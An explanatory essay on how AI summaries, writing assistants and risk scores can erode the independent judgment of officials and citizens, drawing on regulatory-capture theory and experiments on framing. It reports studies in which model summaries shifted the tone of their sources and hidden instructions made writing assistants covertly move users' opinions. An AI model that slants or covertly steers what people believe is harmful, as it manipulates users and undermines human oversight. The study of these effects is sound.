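# Cognitive capture by AI systems: how institutions and publics can lose independent judgment

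## What cognitive capture means

Cognitive capture happens when a person or an organisation relies on another party's account so often that it adopts that party's way of seeing a problem and eventually can no longer form or defend a different one. It does not require bribes or threats. The term comes from the study of bank regulation, and the same concern now applies to people who work from summaries, rankings and recommendations produced by artificial intelligence (AI).

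Suppose an official in a city housing department decides appeals from tenants facing eviction. A file runs to two hundred pages of rent records, letters, a doctor's notes and a caseworker's report. The official used to read all of it, but now reads only a one-page summary written by an AI system. The summary opens with the missed payments, in date order, under the heading "arrears history". The tenant's illness comes near the bottom, under "other circumstances". Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out a letter in which the landlord agreed to wait for the money.

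The page gives the official a frame, meaning the selection, order, wording and categories through which facts reach a reader. Another page drawn from the same file could have opened with the landlord's letter. If the official would have decided the appeal differently after reading that page, the difference is a framing effect. Using a tool for part of a mental task is called cognitive offloading, and most of it is harmless, as with calendars and calculators. It becomes harmful if the official also loses independent analytic capacity, which is the ability to define the problem, weigh the evidence, reach a conclusion and find errors without the AI system. The official's performance with the summary (aided performance) can improve while performance with only the file (unaided performance) gets worse, and the department may never notice as long as the system keeps running.

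Officials already use such tools widely, if unevenly. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 Scottish public-sector staff that found AI in everyday use and average trust of 4.5 out of 10. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can rely on a tool they do not much trust. In a survey of 6,439 Japanese ministry staff, 71.7% of weekly users were satisfied with the government's own AI tool, which saved an estimated 1.83 hours per person each week (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計*, 2026). In the United States, by contrast, 51% of public-sector workers surveyed before an AI course had never used generative AI (Blake, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, 2026). For citizens more broadly, the nearest figures cover people at work. In the US, 28% of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing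 the workplace*, 2026), and about a third of Irish workers use it in their jobs, almost half of them daily (The Irish Times, *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds*, 2026).

### Origins in financial regulation

The economist Willem Buiter introduced the term "cognitive regulatory capture" at a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City conference in 2008 to explain why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had responded to the growing financial panic in ways that suited Wall Street. Older theories explain regulatory capture by material self-interest. A regulator favours the industry because the industry funds the agency, puts pressure on it through Congress, or offers its staff better-paid jobs. In Buiter's account, regulators need no such incentive. In the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013), he described how regulators absorb the views,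 fears and opinions of the firms they oversee through social and working contact, which can destroy "the capacity for independent judgment", or at least impair it. Buiter had once criticised the overlapping US financial supervisors but later came to support them because one of several would probably see what the others missed.

The legal scholar James Kwak gave a fuller psychological account of the idea, which he called "cultural capture". *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a dispute over credit card fees. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which left Citibank's fees subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator,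 and Citibank won. Kwak concedes that someone could believe in good faith that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper for everyone, even though the agency seems to have been doing a bank's bidding. This doesn't explain why officials so often found such arguments convincing when they came from banks.

Regulators lean towards people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know. An anecdote in the chapter shows the influence of group identity. When a team from the new US consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator.

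Kwak admits that cultural capture is very hard to prove, since anyone's beliefs have several possible causes and policymaking does not lend itself to controlled experiments. The book in which the chapter appears sets a standard that the idea may not meet. Its editors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the process or result by which regulation repeatedly turns from serving the public to serving the firms it governs, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do the following:

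- set out a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss insist on intent because an industry can benefit from a rule through coincidence, bureaucratic drift or error, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are a much more common problem. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of their book, Wallach points out that they themselves admit that perhaps no case meets this standard without controversy.

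### When the source is a machine

A system may list arrears before illness without any intent behind the order. The order could come from its training data, the wording of the department's instructions, or the way a filing system labels documents. But if a landlords' association paid for a summarising tool and had it tuned to stress missed payments, the older definition would apply almost unchanged. The official reading the page would be in much the same position either way.

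Even in banking, cognitive capture did not always seem intentional. Mark Calabria, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in ProMarket that capture at the Federal Reserve seemed to come from how information reached it, without a revolving door or pressure from Congress. The New York Fed deals constantly with a small group of banks known as primary dealers. When one of them asks for help, the Fed may well conclude that many other banks need help too. On this account, the Fed mistakes a small part of the economy for the whole, and the housing official makes a similar mistake with a one-page summary.

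In the Carpenter and Moss standard, however, intent helps rule out innocent explanations. Without it, there is no way to distinguish an official who agrees with the machine because the machine is right from one who can no longer disagree. Wallach makes a similar complaint about one of the book's own chapters, which infers capture from business influence over federal rules without ruling out that businesses won the argument fairly.

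The experiments that Kwak thought impractical for bank regulation are fairly easy to run on the influence of AI systems. Nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different bankers talking to regulators, but a housing department can give the same file to two groups of officials with different summaries, and to a third group with no summary, then compare their decisions. Withdrawal tests, which measure how people perform without the AI after a period of using it, and seeded-error tests, which plant known mistakes in its output, work on the same principle. The results can partly replace proof of intent as evidence of capture.

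### How a frame changes a decision

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read about them in terms of deaths.

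| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The rows describe the same choice. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and the gamble, a one-third chance of saving all 600, also saves 200 on average. Yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

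Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds less to the total than the one before. Write v(n) for the value a person places on saving n lives. Because the curve flattens, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Losses flatten as well: 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better than certain death for 400. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which this sketch leaves aside.)

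The effect has held up well, though not everyone shows it. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) notes that about a quarter of participants do not follow the pattern. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, points out that the original wording, "200 people will be saved", does not mention the other 400. The effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which parts of the options researchers omit. Most earlier studies found that it disappeared once both options were fully described, but DeKay found that some of it remained in a study of 1,697 US adults. Omission therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, which matters for summaries because they have to omit most of what is in a file.

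The housing summary also involves a different kind of framing from the disease problem. The two disease wordings are logically equivalent, so a reader whose choice changes with the wording is inconsistent. Kühberger distinguishes this from emphasis framing, in which each version brings out different considerations, as when a government presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Most summaries of a long file frame by emphasis. An official who would decide differently depending on which summary they read may have reasoned well from either, and the fault, if any, is that they saw only one.

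Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of a choice, which depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the decision-maker's norms and habits. Here, "frame" means only what is on the page. An experienced official has habits that counteract this frame, such as asking what the landlord wrote back or restating "200 saved" as "400 dead". Capture wears those habits away until the official sees the choice just as the page presents it.

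### A working definition

Cognitive capture by an AI system has occurred when all of these conditions hold:

1. A person or body relies on the system repeatedly, as part of ordinary work or life.
2. Its conclusions follow the system's frame in cases where another fair frame would lead elsewhere.
3. It can no longer produce or defend an alternative unaided.

This is a working definition for sorting evidence, and related terms cover slightly different ground. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), for example, describes how automation bias, the habit of following automated advice too readily, can cascade from individuals through connected systems until it disrupts what a whole society knows.

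The condition about frames is the most open to abuse. A frame is fair if it reports true facts and a competent colleague could defend it as suited to the decision. People will disagree about which frames are fair, just as they disagree about the public interest, so anyone who alleges capture has to write down the rival frame and argue for it. Wallach warns that accusers can use the word "capture" to dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of an interest without showing why the policy is bad. People could use accusations of AI influence in the same way.

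To check for lost capacity, the housing department could give the official a file with no summary and ask for the best case on the tenant's behalf. An official who can do this only slowly is out of practice, which is less serious than not knowing what to look for. The department as a whole still has the capacity if anyone on the staff can make that case. The definition also applies to publics, though less neatly, because a public has no case file or supervisor. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises the concern that citizens who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker ability to reason for themselves.

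Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency, and weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave it worth having. A housing department could likewise be somewhat captured and still decide appeals better than before, with fewer delays and fewer lost documents. Finding capture there would be a reason to repair the arrangement, but not necessarily to switch the system off.

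### Deference, persuasion and mistakes

Kwak distinguishes two kinds of deference. On questions where expertise matters, laypeople tend to defer to someone with a relevant qualification, which seems reasonable. They also defer to people whose status has no bearing on the question. In one experiment, players who received a "star" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the stars were effectively random. In one culture, people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others, even though hunting skill is no guide to how well someone understands public affairs.

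Suppose the housing department has checked the AI system's arrears totals against the ledger for a year and found them right. An official then has good reason to accept the next total, because the system has a good record on that task. But correct totals are little evidence that the system can judge whether illness excuses the arrears, so an official who accepts its view on that question because the sums were always right is extending trust to a task on which the system hasn't been tested.

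A harder objection is that people can rely on judgments they couldn't make themselves without being captured, as a patient relies on a surgeon's diagnosis. But diagnosis was never the patient's job, and other surgeons can check it, whereas the official is employed to judge, and the department may have nobody else who can. If the system decides better than the official on questions with checkable answers, there is a strong case that the lost ability matters little, provided somebody stays competent to do the checking. The case is much weaker for questions such as how far a tenant's illness should count against a landlord's rent. There is no answer key for that question, so the system has no record on it that could justify deference.

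Cognitive capture also differs from deliberate persuasion. A persuader aims for a particular conclusion and may succeed in a single conversation, and the person persuaded may still be able to argue the other side. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* treats over-reliance on AI and the use of AI to persuade citizens as separate dangers. People who rely on AI so much that they stop forming their own views are presumably also easier to persuade.

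A single mistake does not qualify either. If the summary gives the wrong date for a payment and the official misses it, the official has accepted an error but may well catch the next one. Research on AI and judgment tends to report that AI output shifted people's views, that people accepted its errors, or that they lost a skill. Each finding is relevant to capture, but none establishes it alone. People can change their views because an argument was good, miss an error because they were tired, or lose a skill that nobody needs any longer.

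## How machine-written summaries and suggestions change the frame

An accurate summary can favour one decision over another, as in the eviction appeal. The same can happen when an AI system condenses hundreds of replies to a public consultation.

### From source to reader

Suppose the housing department plans to replace its walk-in advice desk with a phone line and asks the public for comments. Of the 400 people who respond, 240 support the change, mostly because they expect shorter waits, and 160 oppose it. Only 110 of the 400 use the desk. Ninety of those users oppose the change, and 60 of them explain that they can't manage by phone because they hear badly, speak little English or have no phone of their own. Two accurate summaries might read as follows:

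- "Six in ten respondents supported the phone line, most often because they expected shorter waits. Some respondents raised accessibility concerns."
- "More than four in five people who use the desk opposed closing it, and most of them said they could not manage by phone. Over nine in ten supporters do not use the desk."

A manager who read the first summary would probably close the desk, but the same manager reading the second would probably keep it, or at least keep it for people who can't use a phone.

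The first summary counts everyone who wrote in, while the second counts the people who would lose the service. The first also opens with the supporters and leaves the objections for a short second sentence. It replaces "could not manage by phone" with the vaguer "accessibility concerns", which could also refer to a door that is hard to open. "Accessibility" is also a category, and an official can count the responses in a category without reading any of them. Risk scores go further and reduce a whole case to a number. Finally, the first summary omits the fact that most supporters never use the desk. A careful reader may question a vague phrase or an odd heading, but is unlikely to notice that a fact has been left out.

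### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured two of these changes, in tone and in emphasis. They had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of the source:

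framing-change fraction = summaries labelled differently from their source ÷ all summaries

The average across all the models was 26.42%, or about one summary in four.

To measure emphasis, they split each source into three equal parts and compared the summary with each part, using a standard measure of text similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. A summary counts as tilted towards the opening if its similarity to the first part is more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle. The primacy score is the share of summaries tilted this way, and it averaged 10.12%.

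The July 2025 preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, gives lower figures, 21.86% for framing and 5.94% for primacy. It covered only four models. When a peer reviewer asked why the study left out the Qwen and Gemma families, Alessa and colleagues added one model from each, and both had high rates.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
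|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (added) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B (added) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The eight framing rates in the first four rows average 21.86%, and all twelve average 26.42%. The published figure is therefore higher because of the added models, and the original four did not get worse.

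All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and most were small even when they were new. Their rates are a poor guide to how often a current leading model changes a document's tone. But the two most recent models in the table did worse than most of the others, so the table shows no sign that the problem shrinks with each release.

For each of the four original models, on both kinds of text, more than half of the changed summaries were neutral where the source had been positive or negative. The models often toned down praise in product reviews and criticism in interviews, the same softening that turned "could not manage by phone" into "accessibility concerns". Outright reversals, from positive to negative or the other way round, made up at most 4% of any model's summaries.

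One example in the preprint also shows how debatable a change of tone can be. An Amazon customer praised a Samsung tablet at length for its apps, wallpaper, speed and looks, complained about its small storage, and ended by saying they were returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the apps and customisation, listed the faults and ended with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. But the customer did return the tablet, and someone deciding whether to buy one might find the summary's emphasis about right.

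One peer reviewer similarly objected that summarising always means choosing what to emphasise, and that not every departure from the source is a harmful bias. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts that should need little editorial judgment, since a summary of a review ought to keep the customer's opinion and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the peer review, accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, because if every part mattered equally there would be no point in summarising. That seems right, and it makes the primacy score harder to interpret than the framing-change fraction, since an interview may start with its most important question.

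The labels are another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini agreed with customers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it erred independently on a review and on its summary, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label, which is close to the entire rate of change measured for three of the models on product reviews. The true share should be smaller, because an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary and the errors are therefore probably not independent. Still, some of the measured changes are likely to be mistakes by the labelling model.

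Telling Llama-3-8B to be neutral did little to stop it from changing the tone of product reviews. It changed the tone in 14.5% of summaries by default and in 15.2% when the prompt told it to be unbiased and leave the sentiment alone. Of 18 remedies tried, the most effective at reducing these changes made the model less likely to choose negative words. It lowered the rate to 13.6% but raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 18.4%.

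### From a changed summary to a changed decision

A change of tone affects a decision only if readers act on it. After the same reviewer complained that the study had not tested this, Alessa and colleagues added an experiment. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, and then said whether they would buy the products. They chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading summaries and in 52% after reading the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

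The published abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. The experimenters also picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the preprint's figures for Amazon reviews, only about 4% of each model's summaries changed in that direction. The experiment therefore shows that a large change of tone can have a large effect on a small purchase, but not that AI summaries in general raise sales by that much. Since the models more often toned praise down, the overall effect could even be negative.

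*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use because it included summaries that the model wrote without any political instruction. The 1,912 participants, a sample matched to the US population on several characteristics, read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Each participant read either Wikipedia's summaries or a default, liberal-slanted or conservative-slanted version by OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the AI versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

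| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0.14 is small, and means that the average reader of the default summaries held a more liberal view than roughly 56% of the Wikipedia readers, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The default summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, which is a lot for text that nobody had asked to be slanted.

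The result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group. A small but real effect can be missed this way, because each group is much smaller than the whole sample. But an additional analysis, designed to weigh the evidence for no effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups, while the deliberately conservative ones significantly moved only conservatives. The default effect probably exists, but confidence in it would require a larger study with more than two events.

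The comparison with Wikipedia also doesn't show which text was slanted. The volunteers who wrote the Wikipedia summaries made their own choices about what to include and in what order, so the experiment measured the difference between two framings. But Shu and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to give a wide range of similar events a liberal framing, even with a simpler instruction, which suggests that at least part of the difference came from the model.

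### Suggestions that appear while people write

Unlike a summary, which presents its frame once, an autocomplete tool offers one at every pause, while the writer is still working out what to think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

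People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its position in their writing. Laziness may explain part of this, since pressing the tab key is easier than composing a sentence, and people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But people who spent four to six minutes on the task also moved towards its position. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one.

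Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for cases where a tool makes some views easier to express than others and people's opinions follow. One weakness of the study is that participants reported their initial opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced their answers a little.

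A follow-up by much of the same team, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), dealt with this problem. It reports two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with a GPT-3.5 assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-4. This time the researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

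In the first experiment, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

A third group in the first experiment read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. Their views moved less than those of the autocomplete users, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of it to people working the biased points into their own writing. This is consistent with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, because a suggestion can change what someone writes next even if they ignore its wording. Repetition may also contribute, since the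 list appeared only once while the suggestions appeared repeatedly. Psychologists have several theories of why writing something makes people believe it, and the experiments were not designed to test which is correct.

Warning participants that the assistant was biased made no measurable difference to how far their attitudes shifted, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. A government department should therefore not rely on a disclaimer to protect readers of its AI summaries from a slant, although the experiments did not test people reading summaries at work.

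Suggestions can also affect pay decisions. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which people used a writing assistant while they evaluated a candidate called either John or Jennifer. When the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, they offered Jennifer significantly less pay than John. When the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, most of the gap disappeared. Many people would welcome this result, but it came about in much the same way as the others, because the evaluators' judgments changed when the assistant suggested different words.

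These experiments used assistants with a strong, deliberate bias, so they show how much influence is possible. An ordinary assistant's bias may be weaker or vary by topic. The experiments also measured opinions right after a single session, so they don't show whether a shift of half a point could fade by the next morning or build up over weeks of repeated exposure. None of the studies tested whether people could still make the case for the other side, so they don't show whether anyone lost the ability to analyze an issue independently.

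### Trials in government

The UK government holds around 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

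Consult works in two stages. It first looks through all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which policy staff can edit. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes on the list. In Scotland, four officials reviewed the themes, and six reviewers checked the assignments one by one and corrected them where necessary. The main measure of success was the F1 score, which compares the tool's themes for an answer with the reviewer's:

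F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (themes from the tool + themes from the reviewer)

If the tool assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer settles on A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of answers exactly as the tool had sorted them.

However, the reviewers saw the tool's choices before making their own, and they spent a median of 23 seconds per answer, though longer on long answers. A theme that a reviewer left unchanged may be the one they would have picked themselves, or it may just have looked acceptable. The trial measured how often people corrected the tool, which is not quite the same as how often the tool was right. To separate the two, the incubator could give some reviewers the answers without the tool's themes and compare their choices with those of reviewers who see the themes first.

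Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and that the corrections barely changed the rankings. On average, a theme moved by about one place. But in the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes switched places. The tool had found the leading theme in 318 answers and the runner-up in 277, and after the corrections those counts were 250 and 329. A minister who asked for the most common reason would have got a different answer after the corrections than before.

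Consult and the reviewers disagreed most about answers that did not fit the list of themes. Consult used the label "Other" 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. Consult also used "No Reason Given" more often, 1,086 times to the reviewers' 723. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", probably because the respondent had given a reason that the list did not cover. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or were applied to answers that were simply negative. But the reviewers later noticed that the tool had found most of the missing themes in an initial, longer list, then lost them when it condensed that list. Someone who saw only the final table of themes would not know that any had been left out.

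The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, says officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them, and that it will do more testing before deciding on a wider rollout. The reviewers hoped to check only a share of the responses once they had more confidence in the tool. If that happens, policymakers will see the unchecked responses only as the tool has categorized them.

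In 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had staff and an AI model, Meta's Llama 2, summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored both sets on qualities such as coherence and whether a summary picked out references to the commission. The human summaries got 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. The scores are good evidence of how useful the summaries were, at least for a model that is now very old, but they give little indication of whether either set favoured a particular decision.

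### Whether human summaries are any more neutral

None of this shows that people would do better. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their models with human summarisers. They argue that people could not realistically write summaries at the scale on which companies use AI, so what matters is whether the machine's biases are acceptable in themselves. That may be true for millions of product reviews, but it is less convincing for a government consultation, where officials or contractors did the work until recently and could do it again.

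Human reviewers also often disagree with each other. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to only 62% of answers, with an F1 score of 0.81 between them. The tool's 60% and 0.76 compare well with those figures, although the two tests used different consultations and the Scottish reviewers started from the tool's answers. Some of the Scottish reviewers thought Consult reduced their own bias. They could be right, since tiredness or a firm view of cosmetic clinics can also bias an official's reading.

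The conventional method also imposes a frame. A team reads a sample of the responses, agrees on a list of themes and then trains everyone to apply it. If the sample includes nobody who has trouble with phones, the list may have no theme that covers them. Consult draws its first list from all the responses, so on this point it may well be fairer than the people it replaces.

The stronger reason for concern is that a single tool can repeat the same choices everywhere. When separate teams analyse consultations, one may be too kind to business and another too hard on it, and someone who reads several reports may notice the difference. If every department uses the same model with similar instructions, a tendency such as toning down complaints could skew the analysis of most of the 600 consultations a year in the same direction, and officials would have fewer reports produced in other ways for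 comparison.

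## How scores and rankings steer officials

A score gives an official a single number instead of a page of summary to read. Staff with too many cases may never open the files near the bottom of a ranking. Government bodies used such tools long before language models existed. Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Researchers have therefore been able to study real decisions as well as simulated ones.

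### How a score frames a case

Before anyone can build a score, someone has to choose the outcome it predicts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since 2016 they have used a tool that, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Removal is serious and easy to find in the records, but it differs from harm, since a child can suffer for years without a judge hearing of it.

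The score then takes the place of the file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version of the Allegheny tool condensed hundreds of pieces of data into a number from 1 to 20. The tool made two predictions for every child in a report, one about removal and one about further calls to the hotline, and showed staff only the highest result. A 17 could mean that a baby was likely to enter foster care or that the baby's older brother was likely to be the subject of another call.

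Such a number can also act as an anchor, pulling people's own estimates towards it. Scores from 1 to 20 are easy to misread in this way because they show a case's rank, not its probability. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that in Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool, children with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years. Someone who took 20 out of 20 to mean near certainty would greatly overestimate that chance.

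Agencies attach rules to particular scores. Kentucky's 2011 system gave defendants points for facts about their record and their case, and labelled totals of 6 to 13 "moderate risk" and 14 to 24 "high risk". A single point could change a defendant's label, although a defendant with 13 points has more in common with one who has 14 than with one who has 6.

### Ranking 1,000 cases when staff can read 100

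In a hypothetical case, 1,000 households ask the housing department for help with rent arrears, and staff have time to read 100 files. A model ranks the households by their chance of a court-ordered eviction in the next six months. Without help, 80 will be evicted by court order. Another 60 will leave without a court order because the landlord threatens them or changes the locks. The model places half of the 80 in its top 100, which is a good result. It has no information about threats or lock changes, so the other 60 are spread evenly through the ranking.

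| What will happen without help | Files read | Files not read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction by court order | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Forced out without a court order | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Household keeps its home | 54 | 806 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If staff had picked 100 files at random, they would have found about 14 of the households in danger. The ranking led them to 46, so it is worth keeping. But the other 94 households in danger are among the 900 files that nobody read, and staff could not have found them by reading the first 100 more carefully.

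The department may also overestimate how well the ranking works. If it later checks court records, it will see that the model found 40 of 80 evictions, or half. Those records omit the 54 households that left without a court order and whose files staff never read, so the department will not learn that the model found only a third of everyone who was about to lose a home. The cut-off also depends on staffing. The household ranked 101st may be in almost the same circumstances as the one ranked 100th, and staff would have read its file if the department had employed one more person.

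All of this can happen even if an official does not trust the model. Most research on scores concerns a different problem, which is how officials respond to a score on a case in front of them.

### How scores change the weight of risk

Defenders of risk scores often argue that a score only improves an official's estimate of risk and leaves the official free to decide how much risk matters. Green and Chen (2021) tested this claim on 2,140 members of the US public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and half considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Some estimated the risk in each case, while others only made the decision. Green and Chen used the average estimates to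 work out how risky each case seemed to the participants who only made decisions.

They then fitted this equation, in which a "refusal" means either detaining a defendant or rejecting a loan:

log-odds of refusal = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown)

Log-odds are a way of expressing a probability so that it can be added up like an ordinary number, and "score shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If scores only improved estimates, c and d would both be zero, because two people who perceived the same risk would decide alike whether or not they had seen a score. The fitted equation gives roughly these results:

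| Decision | Perceived risk | Chance of refusal, no score | Chance of refusal, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain before trial | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain before trial | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Reject loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |

In the bail setting, people who saw scores became more lenient towards defendants who seemed low-risk and harsher towards those who seemed high-risk. They detained fewer people, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew. In Green and Chen's simulations, the change in how people weighed risk accounted for 1.9 percentage points of that gap.

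In the loan setting, the scores lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Rejections should have fallen a good deal, but they stayed at about 22 or 23%. Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people more cautious. Another possible explanation is that the people who made decisions paid less attention to the reassuring scores, because only the people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy. The decision-makers would then have perceived more risk than is assumed in the equation. This explanation fits the bail result less well, since people who ignored the scores would not have become more sensitive to risk.

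Participants did not seem to notice any change. Those who had seen scores expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. If officials react the same way, introducing a score could change a policy without anyone deciding to change it, and asking staff would not reveal the change. However, the participants were not officials, and they judged 30 short descriptions in about 19 minutes.

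### The Dutch experiments
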